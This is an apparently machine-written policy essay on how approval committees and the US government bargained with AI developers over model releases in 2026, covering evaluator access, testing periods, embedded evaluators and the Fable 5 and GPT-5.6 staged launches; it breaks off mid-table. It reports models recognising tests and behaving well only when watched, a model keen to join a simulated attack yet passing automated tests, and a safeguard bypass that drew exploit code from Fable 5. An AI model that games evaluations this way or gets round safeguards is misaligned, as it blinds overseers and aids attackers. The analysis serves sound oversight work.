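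*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes three major proposals from members of Congress that would go further. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate advanced models and block dangerous ones, while leaving stronger state laws in place.

| Proposal | Main difference | Status on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model | Not law |
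| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Sets no binding federal safety standards | Not law |
| SAFE AI Act | Places government evaluators inside companies, makes developers liable for a model's unintended actions against others and allows limits on how fast capabilities grow | Discussion draft |

The MONITOR Act would come closest to the bargaining model, because a developer would need approval before every covered release. A regulator that could only block releases would have to act in time. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect after 18 months, so even if it passed quickly, the next few generations of models would be left to voluntary promises. Amodei also wants legislation, including mandatory audits and limits on the speed of AI progress. A law binding every developer would remove the main reason Anthropic and OpenAI give for making their safeguards depend on rivals.

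### When the veto-holder moves the bar

The developer also has reason to worry about the committee's promises. Suppose the developer could get approval for a release of 0.4 now. The committee says it will approve 0.6 if the developer first builds safeguards that cost 0.1, leaving it with 0.5. Once the safeguards exist, the committee offers only 0.45. The developer accepts, because 0.45 is better than 0.4 and it can't recover what it spent. After subtracting the cost of the safeguards, it ends up with 0.35, less than the 0.4 it could have had at the start. A developer that foresees this won't build the safeguards, and the committee will get a less safe release.

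The committee may do this in good faith. Its membership can change, or a government can lose an election. New evidence can also make the old standard look too weak, and a committee that could never respond to it would be dangerous.

American drug law addresses this problem by letting a company and the FDA agree in writing on the design of a trial before it starts. The FDA can later depart from the agreement without the company's consent only if it identifies a substantial scientific issue essential to judging whether the drug is safe or effective.

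The FDA has used this exception. It made such an agreement for a trial of Vascepa, a drug derived from fish oil, and the trial succeeded in lowering patients' blood fats. But in October 2013 the agency cancelled the agreement, because studies of other drugs had cast doubt on whether lowering those fats prevented heart attacks. The manufacturer had done what the FDA asked and still didn't get the approval it wanted. The FDA approved a wider use in 2019, after a larger trial found fewer heart attacks and strokes among patients taking the drug.

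An AI release agreement could include a similar rule. The committee would put the standard in writing before the developer starts work. It could then raise the standard for that model only if it identified a new risk and explained why the agreed tests don't cover it. Other changes would apply from the next model onwards. A deadline for the committee's decision would stop it from using delay to get the effect of a higher standard. If the committee missed the deadline, the case should go to another decision-maker, since automatic approval would reward a developer for overwhelming the committee with paperwork.

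## How a veto-holder can tell whether its approval still means something

If a committee would approve anything, its approval is no evidence that the model is safe. But a committee can also lose a developer's cooperation if it keeps raising its standard.

In the earlier example, a model has a 70% chance of being safe, and full release is worthwhile only at 80% or more. Suppose the committee approves 90% of safe models and 20% of unsafe ones. Its approval then raises the model's chance of being safe from 70% to 91%. If rushed testing leads it to approve 60% of unsafe models instead, approval raises the chance to only 78%, which is too low to justify full release. If it approves everything, the chance stays at 70%.

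The committee can't observe its own error rates, but it can check what affects them. It should find out what evaluators can examine, how much time they have, who they depend on, and whether they can deliver bad news.

### What evaluators can examine

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of access to a model. With black-box access, evaluators send the model requests and read its answers, sometimes along with its written reasoning. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internal workings and lets evaluators train it further on their own data. White-box access gives them full access to the internal workings. The paper then defines three overall access levels, which combine the kind of model access with the information and time evaluators get.

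| Level | Access to the model | Information from the developer | Time | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, including versions without safety training | Safeguards, system prompt and brief statements about internal test results | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Also a detailed account of how the developer ran its tests | At least 20 business days | Large jumps in capability |
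| AL3 | White-box | Also full internal test reports and a breakdown of the training data | More than 20 business days | Step-changes in capability, or release decisions that depend on the results |

Under this scheme, a committee that will base its decision on the tests can argue for AL3, but it may have to accept a lower level. As of January 2026, outside evaluators had not tried white-box access on a closed model, and developers worry about leaks of valuable or dangerous information. The paper describes AL2 as clearly feasible for developers.

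More of one kind of access doesn't make up for a lack of another. For example, evaluators with only black-box access to the model may miss a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers, even if the developer gives them all its documents. The committee should ask the evaluators what access they requested and didn't get, and which of their conclusions this affected.

### How long evaluators have

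Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days, or about four weeks, is appropriate for most evaluations. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, collects the testing periods that developers and evaluators have disclosed, mostly in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models.

| Model | Release | Evaluator | Disclosed period |
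|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About 1 week |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days (3 weeks in METR's account) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks, with access 4 weeks before release |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | Access 7 days before release |
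| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

An AI model compiled the list, and miclchen only spot-checked it. The list also leaves out every evaluation whose length nobody disclosed, so the evaluations on it may not be typical. Still, none of the five models released after GPT-5 had a disclosed evaluation period of three weeks or more. In January, Charnock and colleagues judged that evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests or repeat failed ones, so they tend to find only obvious problems.

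Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, received its first version of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026, 12 days before the release. It decided not to give a formal assessment because the experiments it needed would have taken too long to develop. The system card disclosed this. A committee in this position should record that it has no evidence on deception from that evaluator, and should not count the absence of a bad report as a pass.

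### When a model recognises a test

Longer testing helps less if the model can recognise a test and behaves better during it. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a coding assistant that has a 50% chance of being misaligned, meaning it has aims its developer doesn't want. The developer runs 1,000 tests and releases the assistant only if it never writes insecure code.

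If a misaligned assistant wrote insecure code 1% of the time, whether or not it was in a test, it would almost certainly fail at least one test. Passing every test would therefore cut the chance of misalignment to less than 1 in 20,000. But if a misaligned assistant recognised every test and behaved well, it would always pass, so passing would leave the chance at 50%.

The same calculation works for an assistant that recognises some of the tests. If it recognises half and passes all 1,000, the chance that it is misaligned falls to about 0.7%. If it recognises 90%, the chance is still 27%. Running many tests makes up for an assistant recognising some of them, but not when it recognises most of them.

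A single test stage is more vulnerable. The 10% stage in the earlier example caught 80% of unsafe models. If half of the models it caught had instead recognised the stage as a test and behaved well until full release, it would have caught only 40%. A model that passed the stage without an alarm would then have a 79.5% chance of being safe, just below what the committee requires.

The evidence from real models is worrying but incomplete. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) cites a study of OpenAI's o3 during capabilities-focused training. The share of cases in which o3's reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test rose from 2% to over 20%. This doesn't show how often o3 changed its behaviour as a result, and a model can also recognise a test without mentioning it. The paper also reports that Anthropic's automated tests found no severe misalignment in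 a model called Hacker-Opus, although it was strongly inclined to join a simulated attack on Hugging Face.

The committee can ask evaluators to report how often the model seemed to recognise their tests. It can also compare test results with the model's behaviour in ordinary use inside the company. It can look at versions saved during training too, because a model may show a bad tendency midway and then learn to hide it. If the results conflict, the committee should give little weight to a clean result from the final tests.

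### Who the evaluators depend on

A developer usually invites or pays its evaluators, and *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) points out that the developer controls the terms either way. An evaluator that refuses payment still needs access. METR states in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, but companies provide the access and free model use that the work requires. Researchers who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats, according to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026).

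Contracts can also stop evaluators from speaking before a launch, when a warning matters most. OpenAI's evaluators need its approval to publish, and contract excerpts that OpenAI released in 2025 treat anything they discover with an unreleased model as confidential. An evaluator that found a serious danger a week before launch couldn't warn the public without OpenAI's permission. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, its report needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team.

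Evaluators that depend on a developer sometimes criticise it publicly anyway. In May 2026, METR (2026) said publicly that an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR more access. This one case can't show that criticism is always safe for evaluators, but it is better evidence of independence than a series of favourable reports would be.

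Researchers have proposed several remedies. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that lead auditors hold no direct equity in the company they audit, and that staff wait before moving between the auditor and the company. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists public or pooled funding, rotating assignments managed by a regulator, and a legal right to publish critical findings. A simpler option, which needs no new laws, is for a committee to choose and pay an evaluator itself, from a budget management can't cut, and require the evaluator to report to it directly.

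### Evaluators inside the companies

In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks inside Anthropic testing how the company monitors its AI agents. Charnock and colleagues describe this as the first embedded assessment of a leading AI developer, meaning that outside evaluators had access like an employee's. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI in July and August investigating the Hugging Face incident. Anthropic and OpenAI announced longer arrangements in the autumn. Embedded evaluators can check the developer's account more easily because they can examine internal systems and talk to staff. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the danger arose much earlier in development.

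Anthropic announced in October that a METR team had started to receive access like an employee's (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. The company can still require redactions.

These redactions can be extensive. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say when they depended on evidence it couldn't show. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks were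 low, but thought the company's models might already have crossed an early warning threshold. Readers can see that METR disagreed but can't fully check who was right.

OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors in November. It can redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication. The table compares the published terms, including those in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Some details come from Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

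| Evaluator | Where | Scope | Particular limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Six staff with employee-like access | Anthropic can require redactions |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Six staff for four months, studying whether models subvert controls | To publish what employees say, it needs OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Six weeks, reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests | No published results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
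| METR | OpenAI | Two planned assessments, the first on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Works within a selected run and agreed access |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Analysis of models' internal workings | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of what OpenAI promised. Altman had pledged employee-level access in September. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but agrees that the pilot doesn't meet that pledge. Transluce says its own access isn't comparable to an employee's. It can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it.

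Working inside a company doesn't in itself give an evaluator a veto, and Transluce's published terms don't let it stop a release. But the terms require Transluce to send its complete, unredacted findings to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, and let it raise concerns with the committee directly. These findings are more useful to the committee than a public report because the committee can act on evidence that OpenAI has removed from the published version.

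### The dispute over three dismissed researchers

Embedded evaluators also need employees willing to talk to them. In autumn 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that they had been involved in investigating the Hugging Face hack.

The two sides disagree about what happened. Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026), citing TechCrunch and CNBC, reports that OpenAI said it dismissed the three researchers after an investigation and that they had committed a "significant breach of trust". The Wall Street Journal had reported that the case concerned confidential information allegedly shared with an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI denied dismissing them for raising safety concerns.

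In an open letter on 8 October, the researchers denied mishandling sensitive information. They wrote that OpenAI's statements had made former colleagues afraid to speak and work in ways that had been normal at the company. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that they also accused OpenAI of putting corporate interests ahead of safety. The published accounts don't show who is right.

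The committee can see the risk to its own information without settling this. A company may have good reason to punish leaks, but if staff can't tell which conversations are allowed, they will probably say less to evaluators. A written rule could protect anything an employee tells the committee or an approved evaluator in good faith, while still banning disclosure to anyone else. The committee could also interview safety staff without their managers present. The researchers addressed their letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, among others, so it has at least heard their account.

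### Warning signs and how to respond

Approvals can lose their meaning gradually. Suppose a committee with an ideal point of 0.4 has approved a release of 0.4, and each refusal leads to arguments with management that it counts as a loss of 0.03. If the developer asks for another 0.02, the committee loses only 0.02 by approving, so it agrees. After ten such requests, the release is at 0.6 and the committee has lost 0.2. It would have refused a single request for 0.6, because it would have lost only 0.03 by refusing.

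Setting a launch date before testing creates a different kind of pressure. Outside testers worked on GPT-4o from early March to late June 2024, but OpenAI launched the model on 13 May. Testing after a launch can still improve safeguards, but it can't inform the decision to launch. A committee can detect the problem early by asking the developer which results would make it postpone the launch. If the developer can't name any, the tests probably won't affect the date.

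The developer may also change the model after the committee approves it. A new version, a more powerful tool or a weaker monitor can make earlier tests a poor guide. Evaluators often test an early version, so the committee should check how that version differs from the one it is approving.

| Warning sign | What the committee can do |
|---|---|
| Each stage is too small to refuse | Compare every request with the last full review, and require a new one when the total change passes an agreed limit |
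| The launch date comes before the test results | Start the countdown to launch only when the committee has the results |
| The model or its safeguards change after approval | Approve an identified version with listed tools and safeguards, and vote again on material changes |
| The evaluator depends on the developer for money | Pay from a separate or pooled budget and disclose all financial ties |
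| The evaluator depends on the developer for access | Guarantee access for the whole assessment and have a second evaluator ready |
| The committee sees only the redacted report | Make the full report a condition of voting |

These signs reduce the weight that the committee, and anyone relying on its approval, should give to the evidence, but none of them proves that a model is unsafe. If the developer won't fix a problem, the committee can approve a narrower stage or wait.

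### The cost of refusing too much

A committee can also make its approval meaningless by demanding evidence that no developer could produce. In the earlier example, full release of a model that is 90% likely to be safe is worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 4 = 0.5 to the committee. If the committee requires a 95% likelihood, it gives up this gain.

Committees have a reason to withhold approval too often. People will blame them if an approved model does harm, but hardly anyone will notice an attack that a withheld model could have prevented. For example, software makers that can't use the model to find their own security flaws remain exposed to attackers who have a similar tool from another source.

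Suppose this exposure makes refusal 0.5 worse for the committee than it was in the original example. Full release is then better than refusal whenever the chance of safety is above 70%, compared with 80% before. But the committee can also approve access for defenders only. It should ask for evidence that defenders need the model, because a developer could use the same argument to rush any release.

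The committee should record the drawbacks of each refusal as well as what it prevents. It should also tell the developer what evidence would change its mind. A developer that expects a refusal no matter what it does has little reason to improve its safeguards or be candid about its tests.

### Whether to fix a minimum testing period

A rule could require a minimum period between giving evaluators a model and releasing it. The EU code's 20 business days are the obvious starting point. The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard also says evaluators often need at least that long for substantially new systems.

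A fixed minimum would stop developers from bargaining over testing time before each release. If it applied to every developer, careful ones would also worry less about losing customers to a rival that tested for only three days. The committee wouldn't have to use up its influence asking for another week.

A four-week minimum for testing is a greater burden on developers that release models more often. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 73 days after Opus 4.5, so four weeks would have taken up 38% of the gap. Developers could reduce the delay by sharing versions earlier and doing other work while the tests ran. But if they kept improving the model during that time, evaluators might spend four weeks testing a version that was already out of date.

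Restarting the clock after every change would solve that problem, but a developer that found a flaw on day 19 might then leave it alone to avoid waiting another four weeks. The rule should therefore restart the clock after a major gain in capability, but let developers strengthen safeguards without a full restart, as long as there is enough time to check that the fix works.

A four-week minimum may be too long for a small update and too short for a model with unfamiliar abilities. It also doesn't guarantee that evaluators have useful access or that they start work on the first day. A better rule would set a shorter minimum for minor updates, count time only once evaluators have the access they need, and let the committee extend the period for a stated reason.

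Regular assessments could reduce the need for a long wait before each launch. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined companies as a whole, in an exercise meant to be repeated periodically whether or not a release was near. In September, Charnock and colleagues recommended continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. Evaluators who already know a company's systems can spend more of the period before a launch testing what is new. But a long stay at the company may make them less independent, so the paper suggests that colleagues who don't work there review their findings.

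## The staged approvals of Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6

In June 2026, the US government made Anthropic restrict its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, three days after launch. Two weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only about 20 companies at the government's request. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 were both generally available by 9 July. These are the closest real cases to the bargaining described so far, although the government denies that it held a veto over GPT-5.6.

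### The executive order of 2 June

A week before Anthropic's launch, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026). The order gave several agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to create a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency would then decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

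The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework by the same date. Under it, a developer could ask whether its model was covered, give the government access for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose trusted partners for early access. The 30 days come before the release to those partners, so a developer that used the framework would go through two stages before a public launch. The order sets no length for the partner stage.

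Section 3(c) states that nothing in that section authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for releasing an AI model. But the order leaves the agencies' existing legal powers intact. Ten days later, the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models using export controls, which limit what foreigners can obtain.

The order also directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. A government with this aim could find a release either too narrow or too broad, as the theory of veto bargaining requires.

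### How Anthropic lost and regained access for its users

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few Project Glasswing partners for defensive work. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private organisations helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch.

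The directive reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June. It barred all foreign nationals from both models, wherever they lived, including those Anthropic employed. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent it. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The company said the order took effect immediately, while Quartz reported about 90 minutes' notice.

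The letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces it to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed the safeguards and got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic repeated the work with other models and found that weaker ones, including GPT-5.5, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code.

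If Anthropic is right, the bypass gave attackers almost nothing new. The company had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the government's letter contained no technical argument against it. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that officials' broader worry was that Chinese, Russian or other foreign military and intelligence agencies could misuse the models.

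Anthropic complied but objected that applying the same standard to every company would essentially stop new releases. It said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process set out in law, with clear rules and technical evidence, but that this order fell short of that.

Over the next two weeks, Anthropic reviewed the Amazon report with officials and trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. The classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases and passes those requests to an older model. It also blocks more harmless coding requests, so Anthropic made the product less useful to get approval. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

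The government approved a partial return of Mythos 5 on 26 June. More than 100 US companies and federal agencies received access, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, after 19 days offline. Some trade sites wrongly date the return to 18 June. Access to Mythos 5 remained limited, and Anthropic was still working with the government to extend it to other Glasswing partners, including those abroad.

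### What Anthropic promised in return

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick set out the terms in a letter to Anthropic. According to Sobhan, the company agreed to look for and fix security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the power to reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic broke its commitments or if circumstances changed.

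For models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, Anthropic promised to give officials earlier access to the models and their safeguards, and to have its staff work alongside government testers. It also promised to notify officials quickly of significant bypasses of those safeguards, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and help develop a voluntary industry standard.

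Anthropic did not publish how many days of early access it would give or how much computing power it would provide, so outsiders would find it hard to identify a breach of these promises. The main means of enforcement is the government's power to reimpose the controls. That threat is credible because the government had just used export controls against a model that Anthropic described as deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

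The phrase "if circumstances change" leaves Anthropic exposed to a veto-holder that changes its requirements, so the company could keep every promise and still lose access to its customers. The letter, as reported, contains nothing like the rule that the US Food and Drug Administration must identify a substantial scientific issue before it departs from an agreed trial design.

Anthropic has proposed a partial remedy, a scale for scoring bypasses that it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Each bypass would be scored on four criteria: how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily someone could find it. On Anthropic's account of the Amazon report, the June bypass would score low on the first criterion. An agreed scale would have let both sides argue about specific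 criteria instead of general impressions of danger. It would bind the government only if officials accepted it, and they have reason to be wary of a scale written by the companies whose models would be judged.

### How OpenAI released GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month before the preview, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*. The company thought it might have to stagger the release, but it did not expect the government to approve customers one by one or to limit the launch to around 20.

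The request to limit GPT-5.6's release came from two offices in the White House, one headed by the national cyber director and the other responsible for science and technology policy. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* described it as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. A source told Axios that the government stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability and officials wanted to be sure of its safeguards. Lutnick also wanted every relevant part of the government to have tested and approved the model.

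OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that Sol, the most capable of the three GPT-5.6 models, found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers but did not build a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI therefore rated Sol below the Critical level for cybersecurity. But the company acknowledged that such tests can't capture every way people might use a model, and gave this uncertainty as one reason for a phased release.

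The preview began on 26 June. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI submitted the names of customers and the government gave feedback. OpenAI publicly objected that this process kept the best tools from developers, businesses, foreign partners and the people who defend computer systems, and said it shouldn't become the long-term default. It agreed to the preview because it thought this was the best route to a broad release within weeks.

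CAISI ran further tests while OpenAI's experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July, a source told Axios that the administration had cleared a broad launch. Reuters could not immediately verify the report (*OpenAI gets US approval for broad GPT-5.6 rollout, Axios reports*, 2026). General release began on 9 July, 13 days after the preview (OpenAI, *GPT‑5.6*, 2026).

A White House official disputed that the government had cleared anything. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes the official as saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models. Critics disagree. In Fortune, Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, said in effect that the country had acquired an informal licensing system without consistent rules.

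Both descriptions can be accurate. OpenAI called its cooperation voluntary, and the executive order creates no licence, but OpenAI let officials vet its customers and held back the model while they tested it. Whether the government had a veto depends on what OpenAI would have done if officials had refused approval, and there is no public record that they ever did.

### The two cases as veto bargaining

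The table applies the terms of the theory to each case. Some entries are inferences, especially the fallback for GPT-5.6.

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposer | Anthropic, seeking to restore access | OpenAI, although White House offices proposed the limited preview |
| Veto-holder | Commerce Department, through export controls | No one in law, according to the White House; possibly the Commerce Department in practice |
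| Fallback | Both models stay offline | OpenAI keeps waiting, or launches and risks an order like Anthropic's |
| Hidden information | What evidence and terms would satisfy the government | How many customers the government would allow, and for how long |
| First agreement | Mythos 5 for over 100 US organisations | A preview for about 20 companies |
| What made the next stage credible | A classifier that CAISI could test, Anthropic's commitments and the power to reimpose controls | Testing by CAISI, access that OpenAI could withdraw and the recent example of Fable 5 |

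Anthropic's case shows how much the fallback can depend on practical details. The government ordered a ban on foreign users, but Anthropic could not check nationality, so everyone lost access, including American companies and agencies. Suppose a release to Americans alone counts as 0.4 on the scale from 0 to 1, and this was what the government wanted. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, that release would have become the fallback, and the government would have approved nothing broader. Because both models were offline instead, the fallback was 0, and the government would have accepted anything up to 0.8.

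These numbers are only illustrative, and there is no sign that Anthropic shut the models down to improve its bargaining position. But the same logic applies to any future order. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advises developers to consider whether they need controls that check users' nationality. A developer with such controls could keep its American customers during a ban, but the controls would also make the ban easier for the government to impose and keep in place.

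Commercial pressure probably made Anthropic more eager to settle. Bove notes that the company had filed for a stock market listing, which an open conflict with the administration could disrupt. He also cites a Politico report that, before the order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to take Fable 5 off the market voluntarily.

On 26 June, OpenAI had to choose between waiting and launching anyway. Fable 5 had then been offline for two weeks, with no return date. OpenAI's wait turned out to last 13 days and Anthropic's shutdown 19. If a day of waiting and a day of shutdown were equally harmful to OpenAI, launching would have been better only if the chance of a similar shutdown was below 13/19, or about 68%. But a shutdown also disrupts existing customers, and if that made each day of it twice as harmful, the threshold would fall to 34%.

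OpenAI therefore had good reason to treat a voluntary request as nearly a veto, even if it thought a shutdown was less likely than not. The calculation leaves out any goodwill OpenAI gained by cooperating and the benefit of serving 20 customers in the meantime, both of which strengthen the case for waiting.

The cases also differ from the basic model because the White House offices responded to OpenAI's plans by proposing a narrower one. Several offices were involved, and if Lutnick required all of them to approve, OpenAI had to satisfy the most cautious one.

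### Whether either developer leapfrogged

Neither company appears to have used leapfrogging, in which a developer proposes a narrow release, is refused, and then asks for a wider one. The government accepted OpenAI's narrow preview and OpenAI then widened it, which is an ordinary staged release.

Anthropic began with a broad release, which the government stopped. Both sides then agreed to a narrow return of Mythos 5, and all controls were lifted four days later. The first half looks more like a developer asking for a lot and then settling for less. In the second half, the release expanded after the narrower version had been accepted.

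The strategy could hardly have worked for GPT-5.6 anyway, because OpenAI announced on the preview's first day that it planned a general release within weeks. Since the narrow stage was openly temporary, the government's acceptance of 20 customers gave OpenAI very little evidence of how broad a release the government would tolerate.

The government had a possible reason to reject a release as too narrow, because the executive order aims to get capable models to defenders. It could have told Anthropic that restoring access for only 100 organisations left too many hospitals and banks unprotected. There is no public record of such a refusal. One could have happened in private talks, but neither company's account suggests it did.

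### What changed the government's mind

In both cases, the government first insisted on a narrow release and then accepted a broad one within days or weeks. The model gives a rough estimate of the government's preferences. If the GPT-5.6 preview was at 0.1 on the scale and general release was at 1, the government's ideal point must have been at least 0.55 by July, because a veto-holder with an ideal point v will accept at most 2v − 0.1 once a stage of 0.1 is in place.

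Yet a government with that ideal point in June would have approved general release immediately if the only alternative had been no release, so something else must explain the preview. The government may have learned something that made it want a broader release, or it may have held out for better terms because it knew the developer would come back.

The record for Fable 5 fits both explanations. Anthropic built a new safeguard and CAISI tested it, which could have changed officials' view of the risk. But Anthropic also made commitments about future models, which had no bearing on whether Fable 5 was safe. A government that wanted those commitments would have had reason to keep the controls even after its security concern faded.

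The partial return of Mythos 5 is less likely to have changed anyone's mind. It lasted four days before the government lifted all controls, and it gave selected American organisations a version with fewer safeguards. Their experience could provide almost no evidence about whether strangers could break Fable 5's safeguards. Fable 5 itself went straight from being offline to being available worldwide.

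OpenAI's preview was better designed to produce evidence, but mostly about whether legitimate users could still get their work done. OpenAI also wanted to know whether the safeguards constrained misuse. The twenty trusted companies in the preview were a poor test of that, because the government had vetted them to keep out likely attackers. Evidence about misuse had to come from CAISI and other people trying to break the safeguards.

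OpenAI's published figures do not show how much of that evidence was new. The company reported more than 700,000 hours of automated attacks on its safeguards when the preview began, measured as computing time on a standard AI chip, and approximately 700,000 at general release. In the launch post, OpenAI credits partners and expert organisations with helping to strengthen the safeguards during the preview, but it does not list what changed. It also reports that Sol's cyber safeguards block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models, but that figure is not a comparison with the preview.

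The thirteen-day delay may also have been useful in itself, because it gave the selected companies a short head start in fixing their own software and gave officials time to coordinate. It was far shorter than the 168 days that Landolt and colleagues estimated for a different pair of models.

Both companies offered the government something it could check for itself, which is the most useful lesson for a developer. CAISI could run the reported attack against the new classifier, and OpenAI's experts were available to answer questions. Two cases under one government within a month can't establish that this caused the approvals, and no developer relied on its own assurances alone, so there is no comparison case.

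### Whether the promised framework appeared

A White House official confirmed on 3 August, two days after the deadline, that the voluntary framework was complete, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) described it as a way of testing how well advanced models can hack. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported that the administration did not disclose the document, the measures it would use or when companies would begin using it.

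Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies received an overview of the framework at the White House on 4 August. Masnick (2026), in *voluntary testing*, quotes reports by Axios and Wired that the White House did not plan to publish the framework and that developers could submit models up to 30 days before public release. This differs slightly from the executive order, which counts the 30 days back from the release to trusted partners. Masnick, a critic of the policy, complains that uninvited companies were left to guess. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

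Some secrecy makes sense, because a developer could train its model to pass the exact tests if they were public, and details of what the government considers dangerous could help attackers. But the government could publish the steps of the process, the deadlines for a decision and the grounds for an objection without either risk. Without that information, a developer not involved in the discussions doesn't know what it has to prove, and nobody outside the government can tell whether officials treat companies alike. OpenAI accepted the June preview partly because it hoped for a repeatable process. The large developers may now have one, but the public cannot check.

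### Reviews of later releases in 2026

The government seems to have imposed no public restrictions like those of June on any major release between August and early December. The table lists the main releases and the outside review on record.

| Model | Outcome | Outside review on record |
|---|---|---|
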